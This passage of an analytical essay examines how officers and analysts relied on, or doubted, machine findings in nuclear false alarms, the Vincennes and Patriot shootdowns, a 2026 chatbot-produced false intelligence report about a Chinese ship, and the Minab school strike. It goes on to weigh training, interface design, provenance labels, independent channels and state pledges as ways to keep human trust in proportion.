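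Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense, tells a related story in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). A military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Both numbers contain only twos and zeros, which fits the faulty chip of 1980 better than the 1979 alarm, to which writers often attach the story. The link to 1980 is only an inference, and Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him.

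### Petrov's alarm, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the finding its highest reliability rating. The cause was apparently sunlight reflecting off high cloud at an angle that the satellite's designers had not allowed for.

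Moscow has published no inquiry, so the evidence about Petrov's reasoning comes mainly from interviews he gave years later, including ones with David Hoffman for the Washington Post in 1999 and with the BBC in 2013. He said he had expected an American first strike to be massive, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, although his instructions were to go by the computer. The strength of the alarm also made him suspicious, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

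Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. But by his own account, Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a false alarm. He thought at the time that the odds of the alarm being real were roughly even, and he could not be sure it was false until about 23 minutes later. He also told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

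Of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, only the other operators' report came from looking at data again, and it may not have been fully independent, since it concerned the same satellites. His argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles was a sensible judgement about American strategy, but he would have been wrong if the United States had opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet commanders.

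Accounts differ on how close the Soviet Union came to launching. Bruce Blair thought the incident was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. He described the Soviet system then as geared to expect an attack and retaliate quickly. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. But in 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system, and that a decision would have required confirmation from ground radars, intelligence reports and other sources.

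The claim is plausible, though Russia has an obvious interest in making it. Petrov was one officer in a long chain of command and had no authority to order a launch. If he had reported the alarm as real, his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm it. But they might have had only a few minutes to wait, and their leaders already feared an American attack. Nobody knows what they would have done, so it is possible but unproven that Petrov "saved the world".

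### What carries over to machine learning

The 1983 alarm most resembles a mistake that a learned classifier might make. The software misclassified sunlit cloud as a missile launch and reported it with high confidence. Engineers had written the software's rules, so they could look for the one that sunlight had satisfied. With a neural network, they might only be able to retrain it on examples of sunlit cloud and test whether the mistake disappeared.

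The chip failure is much less like a machine-learning error, because its numbers were absurd, which helped people reject them. A language model's mistakes are usually plausible. If a model wrote a false account of an adversary's preparations, the dates, places and motives would probably fit together, and an officer would have no flickering display to raise suspicion.

Test data can get into a learned system as easily as into a rule-based one, so a provenance record is useful for both.

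The officers' experience may carry over least to machine-learning systems. The officers in 1980 worked with systems that raised false alarms often enough that everyone knew about them, and Petrov distrusted his system because it was new. If a filter removed most false tracks, later officers would have fewer chances to learn how the system fails.

### Patriot crews and allied aircraft, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify, track and engage targets with very little human help. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in ten days, killing three airmen.

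The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide. They checked for a transponder signal identifying the aircraft as friendly but received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no direct voice or data link to the headquarters that could have told them about nearby aircraft.

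The British investigators also criticised the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting must have looked like the most dangerous choice.

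On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 after the system had classified it as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without meaning to order a shot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. If that is right, a person took part in the decision without understanding what the system would do next.

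The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* that the system worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. Such reliance on automation might be necessary under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. With missiles so rare, criteria suited to a heavy attack were dangerous to allied aircraft, which is the base-rate problem again.

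The shootdowns support Scharre's premise about deference better than any of the nuclear alarms do, but they do not show that the crews were unusually credulous. A crew with one minute to decide, no link to headquarters and no transponder signal had hardly any way to check the machine.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

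Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official American investigation, completed by Rear Admiral William Fogarty in July 1988, supports only part of that account.

Aegis recorded the aircraft's movements correctly. Its tapes show a plane climbing steadily and transmitting in Mode III, a transponder mode that both civilian and military aircraft use. But Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter by its radar return, and the crew had to work out from the data whether the plane was civilian.

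One operator reported a military Mode II signal, and the crew took it to mean an Iranian F-14 fighter. Fogarty thought the signal had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to listen there. Once the crew suspected an F-14, some reported that the plane was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although the tapes show it still climbing. Fogarty suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. He also concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's information.

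The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time the ship broadcast repeated warnings and got no reply. Someone suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match to the timetable. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not fighting a gun battle, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, partly because of how it was flying.

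"Algorithm aversion" is therefore a loose description, because the crew had no machine identification to reject. They misidentified the plane themselves, then misread or overlooked numbers that should have made them doubt it. The displays made the numbers harder to interpret because they showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an officer had to remember one reading and compare it with the next.

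The case is still evidence against any simple rule that people should overrule machines when in doubt. Closer attention to the system's data might have saved the airliner, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait needed more reason to doubt what their system showed. Neither crew could have known in advance which situation it was in.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship, 2026

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a military operation had nearly gone ahead because of a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence report had circulated that spring, during the war with Iran.

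CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources. The fullest summary in English, Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, allows the following reconstruction:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about that intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and the like, and wrongly identified the cargo.
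4. The analyst used AI a second time to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.
5. Military officials treated it as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found the error.

The second use of AI, which put the finding into a standard report, matters as much as the first. A colleague who sees a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen can tell where it came from and might ask how it was reached. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says that military decision-makers are used to treating standard reports as reliable. The second step made the finding look like an analyst's own work and apparently left readers no sign that a chatbot had produced it. Nothing published suggests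 that this step also added false facts.

This is close to what Shanahan had warned about, a machine-written assessment reaching decision-makers who do not know a machine wrote it. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has established whether the analyst knew of the misreading or what checks the report went through. The term fits the commanders less well, because automation bias means deferring to a machine, and they seem to have thought they were reading a normal report.

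Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for such officers to feel confident and harder for them to see the sources.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The two kinds of product may differ little. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The ship's name, its destination and the exact date are not public. The time between the report and the planned boarding is not public either, so it is unclear whether haste contributed to the mistake.

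The retellings also differ. Ynet attributes the detail about armed personnel preparing to board to all four sources, but Hindustan Times attributes it to only two. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot the signals intelligence, while other accounts describe the chatbot assembling it from government holdings. If the chatbot searched for the material itself, the analyst may never have seen some of the evidence behind its answer.

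The most serious gap concerns how the error was discovered. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. Other accounts of CNN's reporting don't go that far, and Keating writes that CNN's report leaves the matter unclear. A required review may have worked as intended, though very late, which would be evidence for that safeguard. It is also possible that one sceptical officer happened to ask a question, which would mostly be evidence of luck.

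One source said the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been a grave act, but nobody outside Beijing knows how China would have responded. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN.

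According to The Indian Express, a source also told CNN that this was not the only such error since these tools spread through the intelligence agencies. Some officials blamed pressure to produce reports faster. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, reports that several sources thought young analysts in particular were likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. These are insiders' impressions, and no counts support them.

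### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Most of the public information comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* retells that investigation in detail.

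The basic error was outdated data. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. Commercial satellite pictures showed walls separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database. Targeting officials reportedly used images about seven years old that did not show the school.

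US Central Command later used Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI system that combines more than 150 sources of data to help staff choose and process targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. But Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

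The public evidence shows outdated data and a mistaken expectation about what the software would check, but no error by an AI model. Software working as designed could have passed on the same wrong label. In October two members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised the possibility that the military had acted on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Nothing published from the inquiry establishes that a chatbot recommended the school.

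Haste may have contributed more. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target preparation that used to take hours, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams. The building had been there for years, so nothing about it required a decision in minutes. Commanders set the pace, as they reportedly did in Gaza.

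After the strike, Palantir built new tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the tools had already found some anomalies. If it works, this kind of software might have caught the error at Minab, but only with access to the 2019 note or newer pictures.

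The full inquiry could change this account. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials had considered the inquiry nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon maintained that it was still under way.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out how persuasive each finding was, because nobody measured that. "Provenance" means whether the people deciding could trace the finding to its source at the time, not whether investigators did so later.

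| Case | Independent evidence | Time | Provenance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, 1979 | Yes: satellite and radar sites | About 6 minutes | Partly: officers could go back to the sensors | Caught |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Yes: NORAD and its sensors | A few minutes | Partly: NORAD could deny sending an attack report, but the fault took days to find | Caught |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Little at first; radar only later | Minutes to report, about 23 to be sure | Partly: Petrov knew which system had raised the alarm, but not why | Caught on judgement |
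| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes: altitude and speed data, and another ship | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Poor: nobody traced the military signal to the airfield | Missed |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Almost none within reach | About 1 minute | Poor: no link to headquarters | Missed |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | No reliable public figure | Unclear | Missed |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Probably: the original intelligence | Unknown | Hidden by the standard format until late | Caught, for unknown reasons |
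| Minab school, 2026 | Yes: newer pictures and the 2019 note | Years for the site, minutes for much of the target work | Poor: the note was in a separate system | Missed |

Independent evidence existed at Minab and on the Vincennes, but nobody used it in time. In 1979 and 1980, officers knew whom to call, and the people they called had not seen the false data. A warning centre can practise making such calls, whatever software it uses.

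The table's four catches and four misses cannot show how often people catch machine errors. These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, and nobody writes a history of an officer quickly dismissing a false track. The table also leaves out errors that nobody has discovered or that governments keep secret. The nuclear cases were always likely to be ones that ended well, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, probably nobody would have survived to compile the table.

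The totals needed to calculate an error rate are also missing. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the day they struck the school, but a rate of one in 1,000 would be valid only if someone had checked all the others. Pentagon personnel, more than 1.3 million of them, entered tens of millions of prompts into the department's GenAI.mil service in about five months, according to TechRadar. There is no public count of how many answers ended up in intelligence reports, or how many of those were wrong.

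## Whether training, design and rules can keep trust in proportion

Most of the errors people missed in those cases look avoidable in hindsight. Patriot crews could have practised on false alarms as well as real threats, and the targeting database could have included the 2019 note about the school. But making people suspicious of every machine finding would help little, because they would also reject correct ones. A good remedy reduces acceptance of wrong findings much more than acceptance of right ones, and is usable in the few minutes a missile warning allows.

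### Training

General education about AI is the easiest remedy to adopt, since it takes some hours in a classroom and adds no delay during an alarm. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI. Kahn and colleagues note that the declaration urges states to train users well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias.

There is little evidence that such courses work. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little AI background deferred to AI more than complete beginners did, so a short course might do harm. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, but their AI background did not predict which cadets resisted it. Few of the cadets were experts, however, and only 33 of the 236 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

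Knowing the task may protect people from wrong AI suggestions better than knowing about AI does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time when it was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong, so their accuracy still fell by nearly half. The difference between the groups suggests that a warning centre should teach its operators to recognise plumes in raw infrared frames before teaching them how neural networks work.

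Amoroso and colleagues want training to build scepticism as well as familiarity with procedures, partly because users may accept advice only when it confirms what they already believe. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a European Leadership Network workshop whose participants, after a simulated nuclear crisis, reported trusting the AI when it agreed with them and dismissing it when it did not. If officers do the same, they will be least critical of an alarm that arrives in a crisis, when they already expect an attack.

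A more promising kind of training lets people see the software fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail on rare occasions during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. In Burga's simulated crisis, a single visible mistake cancelled the AI's effect on launches.

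Both experiments tested people soon after they had seen a failure, but a warning officer might then see years of correct output. If the software raises one serious false alarm every 10,000 hours and an officer spends 1,500 hours a year at the desk, the officer will see one about every seven years, which is longer than most military postings. Nearly all the failures an officer sees would therefore have to be staged.

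Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screener that it was a test. A warning centre could not safely do this on its live displays, because the 1979 alarm began with test data on live screens. It would need a separate simulator and perhaps an hour a month of each officer's time. Nobody knows how often the drills would have to be repeated. A military could find out by giving different crews a faulty finding in the simulator one month, six months and two years after training.

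The drills could also make people trust the system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it had clearly done better than a person. Training should therefore include correct findings that look wrong. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the 2008 experiment, which Manzey helped to run, if "prevent" means "eliminate".

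### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient they would replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some participants saw an AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a note about its uncertainty. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait for it, or click to ask for it.

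These obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than the simple explanations did, though the benefits were greater for people who enjoy hard thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a commander who chose software by asking users which version they liked might choose a less effective one.

Having people answer before they see the machine's advice may help more when they are in a hurry. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, it reduced acceptance of bad advice by 15 percentage points under the timer and by 5 without it. At a warning desk, the operator could record a rating from the raw infrared frames before the classifier's score appeared. Looking at the frames takes about a minute by the earlier estimate, but a careful operator would do that anyway, and recording the rating adds only a few seconds.

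The main objection is that people may defend whatever they wrote down. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. An officer who had wrongly recorded "high confidence" might be just as reluctant to revise it.

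A warning centre could avoid some of this by having two officers rate the same track at the same time, with only one able to see the score. This needs more staff but little extra time. It doesn't work for tracks that a filter has already hidden, or for a president, who cannot judge raw sensor data.

Amoroso and colleagues also suggest designing systems to slow people down at the most important decisions. That seems sensible when a crisis allows hours, but during a missile warning, a compulsory one-minute pause would take a seventh of the president's time by Blair's estimate, and a third to a half by Lewis's.

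### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

A display of uncertainty takes seconds to read and should make people rely less on a weak finding. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment on student grades, however, telling people that the AI's confidence was low recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy they had lost by seeing its wrong predictions. A display can also mislead if the software's confidence is poorly calibrated, as it may be in a crisis. A warning centre could show how often past tracks with the same score turned out to be missiles, and how many similar tracks the tests included. If only 1 in 100 tracks with a score of 0.93 were missiles, an operator who sees that frequency is less likely to overreact than one who sees only the score.

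Experiments on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI have had mixed results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

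In other studies, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, and Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found it with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people. Participants in the 2025 experiment relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

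In the experiment closest to a warning operator's work, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from case notes and chest X-rays (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). The AI's explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray, much like the saliency maps an infrared classifier might produce.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
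|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary AI | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary AI with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Deliberately biased AI | 11.3 points lower |
| Deliberately biased AI with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They helped this little even though some of the highlighted areas were unrelated to the illness.

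*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, concludes that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of the review, the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. This fits the maze experiments and suggests that a warning centre should prioritise explanations that direct officers to something they can check, such as a particular sensor or report.

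Software could also warn people about their own biases. In the European Leadership Network's simulation, groups played the same crisis three times: first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated misinformation, and finally with added warnings at points where bias might affect the decision. The warnings made no recommendations. The idea is sensible, but the exercise was not a strong test of it because every group went through the conditions in the same order, so any improvement in the last round could have come from practice. Pogrebna and Paul also observe that decisions often depended more on who spoke with confidence than on data, a problem that on-screen warnings are unlikely to fix.

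### Labelling what the machine did

Officials planned to board the Chinese ship because of what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. A label showing that a chatbot had interpreted the intelligence would have given them a reason to check the report sooner. Software could compile such a label as it works, and an official could read it in seconds. Kim and colleagues' result on sources suggests that people make some use of such information.

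A label that said only "AI-assisted" would soon become useless, because analysts may use AI in nearly every report, often just to translate a document or correct the grammar. The reader needs to know whether software made the judgement and whether a person has checked it against the original intelligence. This information also has to be spoken aloud, because a president on a conference call hears a briefing and does not see the report. The briefing officer would have to spend about five seconds saying something like "software drafted this assessment, and we have checked one of its four sources".

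Labels may also lead people to discount good findings. The Israeli personnel in Shandler and colleagues' experiments were less willing to approve a strike when they knew the information came from software. Analysts who expect that reaction will be tempted to leave the label off. A rule requiring labels therefore needs software that attaches them automatically and commanders who don't punish analysts for disclosing that a finding came from software.

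### Keeping one channel free of the model

The remedies so far try to change how people respond to a finding. Governments can also build the system so that one bad model cannot mislead everyone. At least one route from a sensor to the warning team would share no learned software with the others. For example, radar data could reach the team through rule-based software, while a learned classifier sorted the satellite tracks.

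The reason for this rule is that even a rare fault shared by both channels removes most of the value of a second alarm. The two channels can run in parallel, so the rule adds no time to the process. Its main drawback is the extra money and staff needed to maintain two sets of software.

Separate software alone does not guarantee independent errors. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of the same program, which used simulated radar data, but no machine learning, to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A second channel should therefore use a different kind of sensor as well as different code.

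Officers also need a rule for what to do when only one channel raises an alarm. If two independent channels each catch 99 per cent of attacks and officers respond only when both raise an alarm, they will miss about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1. If the second channel catches only 90 per cent, they will miss about 11 per cent. A sensible compromise would be to alert the president when either channel raises an alarm, but to require both for a high-confidence rating. The president could then start gathering information early without treating one model's alarm as proof of an attack.

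A stricter rule would limit machine learning to tasks that people can check afterwards, such as predicting when parts will fail. Following it would take no time in a crisis, but operators would lose any help the software could offer during one. The Space Force's filter could be a partial exception if it at first labelled tracks without showing operators the labels, so that analysts could compare the labels with what the tracks turned out to be.

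Even after operators start using the filter, analysts could review everything it rejects. If it removed 80 per cent of 6,500 tracks a month, reviewing the 5,200 rejected tracks at a minute each would take about 87 hours, or roughly half of one person's working month. The review would come too late to help during an attack the filter missed, but if the filter had wrongly rejected a foreign test launch, the review could reveal the fault before an attack.

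### What states have promised

Governments have mostly promised human control without promising that the people in control will be able to judge machine findings. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, as Pranay Vaddi quoted it to ChinaTalk, promised to keep a person involved in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this pledge that year. Because of the word "informing", these pledges also cover the warning and analysis that precede a decision.

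It is unclear how far back the pledge reaches, since governments decide for themselves which actions are "critical". Chris McGuire, who was involved in the review, strongly supports using AI in early warning and calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. By his account, Pentagon officials found it odd in 2021 that anyone would want to rule out AI in nuclear decisions, and the pledge got into the review almost because they had bigger worries. STRATCOM repeated its key words to Congress in 2025, so the American pledge outlasted a change of president. But an officer who approved every machine finding without looking at it would arguably satisfy the pledge. Amoroso and colleagues propose a better standard, that people must be in a position to assess whether the machine's findings are true.

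The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower and covers only human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Chatham House calls it an agreement, but Vaddi would not, because each government simply put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting.

The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions the working of weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The statement covers the steps after the decision but not the warning or analysis before it. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have denied funding for any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not enact it.

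The broadest text with wide support is the UN General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it the Assembly demands human control and oversight of these systems as a whole, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will put this into practice, but Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The text also lists automation bias among the technical limitations of AI and describes it as affecting training data, which is odd because automation bias is a bias in the people who use the software.

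The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained, which would mean that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain and France voted against a text that takes note of their own pledge. They may have objected to its language on disarmament or to publishing details of their systems, but the vote does not show why.

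Progress in 2026 was slow. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In June, UN members met in Geneva to discuss military AI in general, the first such meeting under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In October, India told a UN committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

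At a meeting on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and specifically warned about AI in early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

| Text | What people are to control | Does it reach warning and analysis? |
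|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledges, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes, where a government considers the action critical |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | No, though it covers the validation of orders |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Yes, though it doesn't name early warning; not binding |
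| Indian statement, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Declaration by the ban treaty's parties, 2026 | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early warning | Yes, but no nuclear-armed state took part |

None of these texts would have applied to the report about the Chinese ship, because boarding it was a conventional operation. The political declaration on military AI does cover conventional forces, and its training clause directly addresses reliance on machines. An early version from February 2023 also included the nuclear pledge about "informing and executing", but the United States dropped it before other countries endorsed the declaration.

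Even a perfectly worded text would be hard to enforce, because Lin is probably right that outsiders can't verify what a program does. Governments could still publish the procedures their officers follow, so that legislators and auditors at home could check compliance. Chatham House suggests that states make unilateral declarations if a joint one proves too difficult, and that nuclear-armed states renew talks in which they explain how they see AI's role in their forces.

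### Removing the deadline

Leaders could also gain time to check a machine finding if they stopped relying on launch on warning. A president who was prepared to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards would not have to decide before the first warheads landed. There would be time to check the satellite warning against radar, and if the alarm was false, the absence of explosions would show it.

Simple arithmetic shows why the choice of doctrine affects how certain an alarm has to be. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the harm from launching at a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Launching has the lower expected harm only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means:

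odds that the attack is real > *F* ÷ *L*

If a mistaken launch would be 100 times as harmful as waiting during a real attack, the president should be more than 99 per cent sure before firing. The single crisis alarm in the earlier example, at 91 per cent, would not be enough. If a mistaken launch would be only 5 times as harmful, 83 per cent would be enough, and the same alarm would justify a launch. These ratios are invented, but anything that helps a country's forces survive an attack makes *L* smaller and so raises the standard of proof. For a country with submarines at sea, *L* is mainly the value of the silo missiles it would lose, while *F* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

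The main argument against giving up the option is that keeping it helps deter an attack. If Russia were sure that the United States would wait, it could plan to destroy some 400 American ICBMs in their silos. It can't count on that as long as it thinks the missiles might be launched before its warheads arrive. The usual reply is that the attack would still leave Russia much worse off. Russia would use 800 warheads, two for each silo, and the surviving American submarines could still destroy most of its cities. This reply seems convincing as long as the submarines can survive and receive orders.

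The second condition may be harder to meet. An attack could kill the president or cut the links to the forces, so a government that planned to wait would need command posts and communications that could survive, and successors ready to take over. These are expensive, but they would make waiting safer whatever the official policy said. Without them, a government might abandon a policy of waiting within the first few minutes of a real alarm. The United States already has a policy of not relying on launch on warning, but it would make a difference only if commanders practised waiting in exercises and presented it to the president as a normal option.

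Other countries might not follow. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military describes China as moving towards its own form of launch on warning, which would add another country whose leaders have minutes to judge an alarm. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution on the danger of keeping forces on hair-trigger alert, and News India Times reports that India still advocates taking weapons off high alert. Critics worry that rivals would race to put their weapons back on alert in a crisis. An American decision to wait would avoid this problem because no one would have to dismantle or disable a missile, and it would reduce the danger of an American mistake even if Russia didn't believe the United States would wait.

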